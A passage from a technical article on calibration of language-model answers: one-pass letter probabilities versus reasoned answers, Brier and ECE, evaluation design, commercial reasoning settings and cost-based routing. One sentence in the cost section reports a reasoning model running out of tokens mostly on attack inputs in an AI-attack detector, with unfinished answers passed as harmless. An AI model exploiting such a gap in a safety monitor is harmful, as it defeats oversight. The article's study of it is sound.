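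Two common measures compare such probabilities with results: the expected calibration error (ECE), used earlier for Jev, and the Brier score. In the ECE formula below, n is the number of answers and $n_m$ is the number in bin m. The Brier score is the average squared difference, without bins, between each probability $p_i$ and the result $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

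$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr| \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Suppose a model routes ten tickets. It gives its chosen team a probability of 0.9 on five of them and 0.6 on the other five.

| Stated probability | Tickets | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
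| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the Brier score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns that a low ECE can be uninformative, because a model that states its average accuracy for every answer looks perfectly calibrated. The next table adds that case and a third, in which written reasoning corrects two of the four mistakes but raises every probability to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

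| Ten tickets | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every ticket | 60% | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| After reasoning, 0.99 for every ticket | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the Brier score improves because more answers are right, although the probabilities no longer help identify which two are wrong. Some papers add up the squared errors over all the options instead of using only the chosen one. With two options this doubles the score, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

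### Why the answer token repeats the reasoning

Suppose the model has just written that an unpaid bill caused the customer's lockout and that the ticket therefore goes to billing. The next forward pass will give A a probability near 1, because the text has already named the team. If the text had wrongly concluded "account access", C would get a probability near 1 instead. Most of the uncertainty was in which reasoning the model would write. If seven runs in ten conclude "billing" and three conclude "account access", the model's overall probability for A is

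$$P(A) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

A single run shows a confidence of 0.99 or 0.01. A confidence of 0.7 appears only across repeated runs, as the share that agree on the most common answer. Researchers call this share consistency.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They masked every mention of the final answer in the model's reasoning, then recomputed the probability of that answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers stayed the same, so a change in accuracy can't explain the recovery.

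Finlay and colleagues trained models to write down a probability both before and after reasoning, because a model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem beforehand but can judge the particular answer it reached afterwards. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight, and the target afterwards is 1 for each successful attempt and 0 for each failed one. On a mathematics test, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single estimate. A reasoning-trained model can thus learn to give a useful early estimate in a few tokens, but that estimate is of its own chance of success and does not give a probability for each option.

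### Calibration in the two positions

The most direct comparison is in *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025), in which seven ordinary models answered the MMLU questions twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen letter each time. The middle columns below cover only questions on which a model chose the same letter both times.

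| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, after reasoning | Same letter, direct | Same letter, after reasoning | Brier, direct | Brier, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
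| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

On the same-letter questions, accuracy is identical in the two conditions, so the rise in ECE for all seven models comes entirely from higher confidence. Over all questions, the two OpenAI models are slightly better calibrated with reasoning because it corrected enough of their answers to offset the higher confidence. Confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones.

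Those models reasoned because they were prompted to. Welch and colleagues also compared the ordinary release of Qwen3-VL-8B with its reasoning-trained counterpart. The ordinary model's direct answers averaged between one and four tokens, which is close to a single forward pass. The last three columns use the ranking score from the masking test.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning-trained | Ranking, direct answer's probability | Ranking, probability after reasoning | Ranking, agreement of ten reasoned answers |
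|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3 | 77.2 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9 | 56.0 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Expert subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1 | 56.6 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6 | 80.3 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The reasoning-trained model's answer probabilities are less useful for identifying errors on all four tests, and almost useless on mathematics. ECE shows only part of this, because it rose from 0.06 to 0.23 on pet breeds but fell from 0.21 to 0.19 on mathematics, where accuracy improved by 17 points.

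One-pass probabilities may be well calibrated because of pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many replies to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. If such a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would make it better at predicting text. Pretraining should therefore correct the error, provided the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. It usually can't when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet, and calibration did break down with chain-of-thought. It also broke down after instruction training with reinforcement learning, even for one-word answers, so a reasoning-trained model's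 one-pass probabilities need checking too.

These results seem to conflict with those of Welch and colleagues, who found that reasoning improved the calibration of consistency in all 16 combinations of model and test. But their models were already instruction-tuned and were often badly calibrated to begin with.

Confidence that a model states in words behaves differently again. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that six reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models are generally overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning, especially when the extra reasoning doesn't raise accuracy. Reasoning models can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than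 ordinary ones, so the papers disagree mainly about the effect of longer reasoning, which may depend on the task.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A one-pass probability is useful only if it reflects the answer the model would give. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token answers often differed from written ones, and were more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options. It recommended reading the written answer instead. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also generally scored higher on MMLU. Later work traced part of the problem to where the software reads the token, since a suitable opening phrase recovered 38 points for Gemma 2 9B.

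*Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of reading an answer from the first forward pass. Each method scores an option by the logits of its text instead of its letter, using the first token, the last token, or the average or sum over all tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the first-token method and for written answers.

| Model | MMLU, written | MMLU, first token | CommonsenseQA, written | CommonsenseQA, first token |
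|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 36.5 | 29.7 | 31.8 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58.9 | 27.0 | 70.7 | 32.4 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 25.5 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 48.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 52.1 | 30.5 | 65.1 | 46.8 |

Instruction training roughly doubled Mistral's written score on MMLU but left its first-token score unchanged. This is more likely due to how the researchers read the first-token answer than to a skill the model has only in writing. The prompt told the model to begin with "The correct answer is", so the first token should have been "The", not part of an option. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the prompt listed the options for the one-pass methods. Lewis-Lim and colleagues read option letters instead, and an ordinary Llama model of the same size averaged 52.8% on their nine sets of questions.

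The one-pass methods did much better on a list of 94,739 diagnosis codes. The instruction-tuned Llama model found 57.8% of the correct codes by writing and 55.7% with the best one-pass method, although the one-pass method always got 20 guesses. On the multiple-choice tests, reading the first token was 4 to 32 times faster than writing.

### Do the probabilities add up?

Calibration compares probabilities with results over many cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the probabilities for a single case are consistent with one another. A model could give a 70% chance that a customer wants a refund and, when asked the opposite question, a 60% chance that the customer doesn't. Li, He and Li point out that software would then act differently depending on how the developer phrased the question.

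Li, He and Li tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, which were pairs of sentences and medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked which label is correct. They turned Qwen's reasoning mode off and took its probabilities from the first token. The table shows the average size of each violation.

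| What should hold | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "It is X" and "it is not X" sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| The three labels, asked separately, sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions agree | 0.091 | 0.131 |

When its answers were read from the first token, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev did so in one pair, but answered "yes" to both in 31. When Qwen instead wrote its probabilities as numbers, its average error on negation fell from 0.293 to 0.122 and it leaned towards "yes", which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from reading the first token. On pairs where both models gave the original statement similar probabilities, Jev's average error was still lower than that of Qwen's first-token answers (0.028 against 0.257).

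Jev isn't consistent either. Its answers vary slightly when a question is repeated, but its error on negation is about five times what that variation would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and the total exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. A developer who asks a separate yes-or-no question about each team therefore shouldn't treat the answers as shares of a whole. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem because its probabilities always sum to 1.

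Some of the inconsistency may come from sensitivity to wording. Jev's answers to "not X" and to "one of the other two" differed by 0.060, nearly as much as its error on negation, although the two questions mean the same thing. Li, He and Li also didn't test Qwen with written reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning would have made it more consistent.

### What the confidence score contains

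Many decision models return a "confidence" value beside the probabilities. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open models of this kind, without Jev, and found that the value adds no information. Ollama, the program that ran the models, calculates it from the highest probability and the number of options K:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

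For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the formula gives a confidence of 0.844. An earlier version of Ollama used a different formula that would have returned 0.632, so the software update would have changed the decision in an application with a threshold of 0.8. The value can also mislead when an application merges options. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, merging the last two gives an answer with a probability of 0.60, but the reported confidence is still 0.10.

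The audit also compared ways of getting a probability. Tev1-4B is a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B. The three tests are judging whether one text implies another (e-SNLI), the same task with misleading overlaps in wording (HANS), and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Each test has 300 items, and each table cell gives accuracy in percent, then expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model and method | e-SNLI | HANS | Triage |
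|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-4B, one pass | 93.3, 0.029 | 93.3, 0.030 | 98.0, 0.108 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, letters in one pass | 86.7, 0.041 | 89.0, 0.030 | 95.0, 0.107 |
| Gemma 4 8B, letters in one pass | 68.7, 0.286 | 81.0, 0.144 | 99.7, 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 8B, probability stated after reasoning | 74.0, 0.173 | 91.7, 0.052 | 97.0, 0.111 |

Decision training improved accuracy on all three tests but barely changed calibration. Written reasoning improved Gemma's calibration on the first two tests and worsened it on the third. These calibration figures are based on the model's stated probabilities, so they don't contradict the finding that answer tokens become overconfident.

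Poor calibration is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on labelled examples, cut Tev1-4B's calibration error on triage from 0.108 to 0.015. Clearer wording can help even more. When Delaunay asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", Tev1-4B answered yes for every urgent patient as well as every critical one, and its ECE was 0.269. After he rewrote the question to exclude merely urgent cases, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 88.7% and ECE fell to 0.070.

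### The missing grounds for the answer

A one-pass answer also includes no reasons. If a model writes that the customer's card expired, that the bill is unpaid and that the exception therefore applies, a support worker can check each claim against the ticket. The worker can't tell from a score of 0.64 for account access that the model missed the exception.

The usual reply is that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Delaunay cites earlier audits that found this in explanations people considered plausible. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model answering which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then correctly chose it as the one that isn't. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it gave the same answer without reasoning.

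This weakens the case for treating written reasoning as an explanation, but the text can still affect the answer. Qwen3-14B became less accurate when Carlon and colleagues gave it reasoning about another question, so the model was using the written reasoning. The text is probably a better guide to how the model reached its answer on problems that need intermediate results than on simple classifications, which the model could have answered without it. Readers can also check the claims in the reasoning, even when it is unfaithful.

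One-pass models allow a partial substitute for written reasoning. Because each answer takes little compute, software can remove different combinations of words from the input and measure how the probabilities change. Delaunay did this with 512 combinations per input, which took 13 to 54 seconds on the faster decision models. For the larger models, 51 to 58% of the words that most affected the probabilities were in the sentences describing clinical signs, compared with 45 to 53% of the words that ordinary models gave as reasons for their answers. This method can show that "expired" influenced the routing of a ticket, but not whether the model applied the exception correctly.

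### A cheap probability for every option

A one-pass answer can provide a probability for every option, which a single reasoned answer usually lacks. These probabilities are useful in automated grading. Suppose a grader's most likely score for each of two essays is 7, but the remaining probability is on 8 for the first essay and on 5 for the second. Averaging the scores by probability ranks the first essay higher, whereas using only the most likely score produces a tie.

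Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on pairs of replies that people had ranked. Using the average score was more accurate than using the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Written reasoning narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half, so averaging could help less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 72.7% accurate after reasoning and 79.3% without it. Reasoning still helped the smaller models when they compared two replies directly to pick the better one.

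In Delaunay's tests, Tev1-4B answered in about 0.13 seconds, while Qwen3.5-4B took 18 to 29 seconds with written reasoning. Qwen also reached its 2,048-token limit before answering on 39 to 48% of the inputs in the three tests above. In a test of detecting attacks on AI systems, 59 of its 63 unfinished answers were on attacks, and the software treated unfinished answers as harmless. A larger token limit would reduce such failures but make the model even slower.

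Software can also get graded probabilities from a reasoning model by running it repeatedly and counting the answers. Duan and colleagues' training method is designed to provide the same information in a single pass. Whether repeated reasoning is worth the extra computation depends on the task. In the mathematics test used by Welch and colleagues, agreement among ten reasoned answers picked out errors far better than the ordinary model's direct probabilities (0.77 against 0.43), but the ten answers took about 13,700 tokens of reasoning per question. On pet breeds, the direct probabilities did much better than the ten reasoned answers (0.71 against 0.22) and used a tiny fraction of the computation.

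## How to design an evaluation that separates the effects

The value of written reasoning varies so much between tasks that a team has to measure it on its own tasks, comparing conditions that differ in only one respect. Two models and four ways of answering are enough to separate suppression loss, retained gain and format cost.

### Two models and four ways of answering

As before, R is a reasoning-trained model and I is its ordinary counterpart, here built from the same pretrained network. Each answers every question in four ways:

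- Free text. The model reasons and answers in its own words, and the evaluator works out afterwards which option it chose.
- Reason, then letter. The model reasons in its own words. Software then closes the reasoning, adds an opening such as "Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the option letters.
- Reason in schema. The model fills in an enforced record, with a text field for its reasoning followed by a field for the answer. R's built-in reasoning has to be off, or R will do its reasoning before the record begins.
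- One pass. Software adds the same opening directly after the question and reads the letters.

Here are invented results for 1,000 support tickets, in percent correct:

| Condition | R | I | R's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86 | 74 | 12 |
| Reason, then letter | 85 | 73 | 12 |
| Reason in schema | 81 | 70 | 11 |
| One pass | 62 | 59 | 3 |

The retained gain is R's lead in the last row, 3 points. The other quantities come from subtracting one row from another within a column:

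| Quantity | Rows | R | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression loss | Reason, then letter − one pass | 23 | 14 |
| Format cost of a letter after free reasoning | Free text − reason, then letter | 1 | 1 |
| Format cost of reasoning inside the record | Free text − reason in schema | 5 | 4 |

The suppression loss is measured from the "reason, then letter" condition because that condition differs from the one-pass condition only in the reasoning text. Both end with the same opening and the same letters. If the loss were measured from free text instead, R would lose 24 points, one of which is due to the answer format.

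Even someone who only cares about model R needs model I for comparison. R loses 23 points and model I loses 14, so only 9 points of R's loss reflect its reasoning training, whose effect falls from 12 points to 3.

### Controls

Both models should see the same questions and options in all four conditions. Each question should appear with its options in several orders, so that every option takes every letter once, and these orders should be the same in every condition. Otherwise, if the right answer happened to be A more often in the one-pass runs, a model that favors A would score higher in those runs without being better at answering the questions.

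The evaluator should also try several wordings of the prompt and several openings for the reply, because a single setup can mislead. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw little change when they varied the option labels or the "Answer:" opening, although the opening made a large difference for Gemma 2 9B. They also measured 53.0% on MMLU for R1-Distill-Llama-8B without reasoning, where guessing gives 25%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had found the same model no better than guessing in one pass on nine other sets of questions. The questions and prompts both differ, so either could be the cause. But the model can evidently beat guessing in one pass in some setups, which the earlier result alone did not suggest.

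Because both models answer the same questions, a paired test can detect much smaller differences than a comparison of two separate percentages. Suppose the one-pass answers to the 1,000 invented tickets divide like this:

| | I right | I wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R right | 510 | 110 |
| R wrong | 80 | 300 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 810 tickets on which both models are right or both are wrong, because they don't show which model is better. It uses the other 190, and R is right on 110 of them. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. The retained gain is 3 points, with a margin of error of 2.7. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would get a margin of 4.3 and couldn't rule out a gain of zero.

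If each ticket is asked in four option orders and three wordings, the evaluator should average its twelve answers and treat the ticket as the unit of analysis, because the answers aren't independent. If two models disagree on 19% of questions, as here, a test needs about 23,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.8 points, the size of QwQ's average gain. Even then, the result describes only one pair of models. A claim about reasoning training in general needs several pairs, because retraining alone changed a small model's JevBench score by nearly 12 points.

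### Finding the answer in the text

An evaluator can read a one-pass letter directly but has to search for an answer at the end of 2,000 words of reasoning. When the search misses a right answer, the evaluator marks it wrong. This lowers the measured accuracy with reasoning, so the loss from suppressing reasoning looks smaller than it is.

Jo and colleagues scored five reasoning-trained models on MMLU, using five rules to find the answer in each model's output. One rule looked for fixed phrases such as "The answer is", and another looked for the last capital letter standing alone. Which model scored best depended on the rule. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B scored higher than both larger models in its family. Models sometimes put the letter inside mathematical markup, wrote out the option's text instead of its letter, or changed their answer late in the reasoning. On questions asking which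 statement is *not* correct, a rule could pick out an option that the model had called correct while reasoning.

Jo and colleagues propose an alternative close to "reason, then letter". They give the model the question and its own reasoning again, add "Answer:", and choose the most probable option. The table combines these scores with the same models' one-pass accuracy. For the search rules, it uses the rule that scored best for each model.

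| Model | One pass | Best search rule | Letter read after reasoning | Loss, by search rule | Loss, by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | 87.1 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 11.4 | 14.5 |

For Qwen3-32B, the search rule hid more than half of the loss from suppressing reasoning. It also made the model look far less dependent on reasoning than the 14-billion-parameter one, although their losses differ by less than a point.

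On harder tests, the choice of rule can outweigh every other effect. The fixed-phrase rule gave Qwen3-32B 15.3% on MMLU-Pro, while reading the letter gave 77.0%. On GSM8K, the two methods gave 3.3% and 95.0%. The second method doesn't always score higher. On GSM8K, it gave Qwen3-8B 91.1%, while a tuned search rule gave 91.9%.

The model under test should do the second reading itself, because a different model may add its own knowledge. A Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters scored 86.9% when it read Qwen3-32B's reasoning, almost the same as Qwen3-32B's own 87.1%, so the answer is usually plain from the text. But when Qwen3-8B read R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning, the score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%, and some of that gain probably came from Qwen's own knowledge.

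A model used as a judge can be badly wrong. Jo and colleagues had several models grade Qwen3-32B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Qwen3-32B itself marked 3.1% of them correct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B marked 93.9% correct, and a model built to check answers marked none correct. A comparison with human judgements confirmed that these graders were biased towards one verdict. Evaluators who use a model as a judge should first compare its verdicts with a few hundred human labels.

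Simple rules do much better on short replies. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of matching about 2,000 replies to the options of a personality questionnaire, a school science test and MMLU-Pro. The simplest method chooses the option with the highest share of its words in the reply. If there is a tie or no match, it records no answer.

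If the reply to the login ticket is "The account is locked over an unpaid invoice, so billing," the option "billing" scores 1 and "account access" scores ½, so the method picks billing. If the reply is "Billing, not account access," both options score 1 and the method records no answer, although a person would easily see that the reply means billing.

This method did better overall than four types of small neural classifier trained for the task. One type correctly classified 90% of the questionnaire replies but only 65% of the MMLU-Pro replies. All the methods did worse on wordier replies, which may explain why searching works so poorly on long reasoning. For free text, an evaluator should therefore remove the reasoning and search only the final reply.

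Some replies contain no single answer. Stroligo and colleagues' annotators found none in 3% of the science replies, 10% of the questionnaire replies and 22% of the MMLU-Pro replies. In the tests by Jo and colleagues, 3 to 7% of runs were still reasoning at the 4,096-token limit. Forcing a letter out of an unfinished run is a reasonable way to find out what the model has worked out so far, but it is misleading when the application would have received nothing. The evaluator should choose a rule for handling these replies before seeing the results and report their share separately.

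### Models with no off switch

With an open model, the evaluator controls every token and can be certain that no reasoning precedes a one-pass answer. With a commercial model, whether the answer is free of prior reasoning depends on the developer's settings. The table summarises the documentation as of October and November 2026.

| Developer | No off setting | Reasoning can be switched off |
|---|---|---|
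| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (each at some effort levels) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Gemini 4 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may write reasoning-style text in its reply even with reasoning off. Starting the reply for the model would prevent this, but Anthropic's *Thinking* states that Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that do so. An evaluator can at least read the first token's probabilities on GPT-6 Luna, though OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows this only when the reasoning setting is "none".

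On some Claude models, a developer can also prevent written reasoning by requiring the model to call a tool, which is a function that takes arguments of declared types. According to Anthropic's documentation, the response then starts with the call and contains no reasoning. Requiring a call to a tool whose only argument must be A, B, C or D would therefore produce something close to a forced answer. According to the same documentation, this works on Claude Fable 5, which has no setting to turn reasoning off, but Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject forced calls.

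A tight limit on output length is a poor way to restrict reasoning, because reasoning counts towards the limit and the model may use it all up before it answers. OpenAI warns that a request that runs out this way can cost money and return nothing visible, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise recommends a lower reasoning level instead of a small limit.

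The lowest reasoning setting on Gemini 4 models is "low". They don't support the "minimal" level of some earlier models (Google Cloud lists the levels for each), and even "minimal" only comes close to zero reasoning. An evaluator can report accuracy at the lowest setting, along with the number of reasoning tokens, but shouldn't call it one-pass accuracy. If a model scores 90% at high effort and 84% at low, and accuracy rises with effort, its suppression loss is at least 6 points and could be much larger.

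Analyzing only the questions on which the model happened not to reason does not solve this problem, because those questions tend to be easy.

The evaluator should check every response for hidden reasoning. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic returns a reasoning block, which many models leave empty by default, so the evaluator should look for the block rather than for text in it. The evaluator should also check whether the prompt and answer tokens add up to the reported total. In an example on Google's developer forum, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, the prompt had 15 tokens and the answer 18, but the total was 175. The other 142 were presumably reasoning. Another developer's post there, *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, reports that an outdated software library left out the reasoning tokens and that setting the reasoning budget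 to zero had no effect.

An evaluator who can't get a true one-pass answer from a flagship model can run the full design on a pair of open models and test the flagship only in the conditions it allows. However, the points the open models lose when reasoning is suppressed don't predict the flagship's loss. Qwen4-Max lost 6 points on GSM8K, while a smaller model in the same family lost 60. If the evaluator can request a single-token answer but can't enforce it, they should report the share of replies that run long next to the score.

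### Which score supports which claim

A claim about deployment needs a score measured under the condition the application will use, with answers extracted the way the application will extract them. In the invented example, if the software takes a letter from the first pass, R's score is 62% and its advantage over I is 3 points. Quoting 85% would then be wrong, even if it was measured carefully. If the software lets R reason first, 85% is the right figure, minus any correct answers lost because the reply arrives too late or the software can't read it.

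For a claim about capability, such as "R can apply a rule with exceptions", the headline score should come from the "reason, then letter" format with a generous token limit. This format lets the model reason in writing before it answers, and the final letter is easy to score. A one-pass score of 62% doesn't refute the claim, because it measures what R can do without writing out its reasoning first. Free-text answers can serve as a check, but the scorer has to find the answer in the text and may miss a correct one.

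A claim about reasoning training itself needs R's lead over I in the same condition.

### Equal cost and equal delay

Written reasoning is more accurate in most of these comparisons, but it usually accounts for most of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 600-token ticket would cost 0.6 cents to read, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning about it would cost 5 cents.

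A fair comparison at equal cost gives each model the same budget to use in whatever way works best for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and Claude Haiku 5.5 from $0.10, with output from $0.50. An immediate answer from Sonnet on a 600-token ticket costs about $0.0012. Reading the same ticket with Haiku costs $0.00006, which leaves $0.00114 for 2,280 tokens of reasoning. The evaluation should therefore test whether Sonnet answering immediately beats Haiku after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and the result may differ between tickets and arithmetic. A model that answers immediately can also use extra budget by answering with the options in several orders and averaging the probabilities.

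The result may reverse at equal delay. Haiku must write its 2,280 tokens one after another, which takes too long for an application with a one-second deadline. To test this, the evaluator sets a deadline and counts late answers as wrong. The slowest answers then matter more than the average. In a forum post titled *thinkingLevel*, a developer reports that a Gemini model on its "low" setting used 63,853 reasoning tokens on a 42-token prompt and returned no answer.

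### Sending the hard cases to a reasoning model

Many applications don't have to choose. A one-pass model can answer every ticket, and software can send the ones with low confidence to a reasoning model. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and both models have answered the same 1,000 tickets, with these invented results:

| One-pass confidence | Tickets | Right in one pass | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
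| 0.9 or more | 700 | 672 | 679 |
| Below 0.9 | 300 | 150 | 255 |
| All | 1,000 | 822 | 934 |

The mixed system keeps the one-pass answer for the 700 confident tickets and uses the reasoned answer for the other 300, so it gets 672 + 255 = 927 right. The cost estimate again assumes 600-token tickets and 1,000 tokens of reasoning. At $0.042 per million input tokens, Jev reads all 1,000 tickets for about $0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, costs $0.0224 per ticket.

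| System | Right | Cost per 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| One pass only | 822 | $0.03 |
| 300 random tickets sent on | 856 | $6.75 |
| 300 least confident tickets sent on | 927 | $6.75 |
| Reasoning for every ticket | 934 | $22.40 |

The row for random tickets shows how much the confidence score contributes. A mixed system that sends 300 random tickets to a stronger model already does much better than one pass. Choosing those tickets by confidence adds another 71 right answers at the same price.

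An evaluator has to measure the reasoning model on the tickets it will receive. It gets 93.4% of all tickets right but only 85% of the 300 that were hard for the one-pass model. Applying the overall figure to those 300 would predict 952 right answers from the two models together across all tickets, which is 25 too many and more than the reasoning model gets when it answers every ticket.

The threshold should be chosen on a separate set of tickets, because the best threshold on a test set is partly luck. The test should also include the kinds of input on which confidence is a poor guide to errors. In this example, 28 wrong answers are confident enough that they are not sent to a reasoning model. Jev's confidence barely flagged outdated account summaries, so if a batch of tickets contained them, that number could rise sharply while the share sent on stayed the same.

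The 700 tickets with confident answers also get them almost immediately, but the other 300 wait for both models, which takes slightly longer than going straight to Opus.

The mixed system costs $15.65 less per 1,000 tickets than reasoning about every ticket, but it misroutes 7 more. It is the better choice if a misrouted ticket costs the company less than about $2.24.
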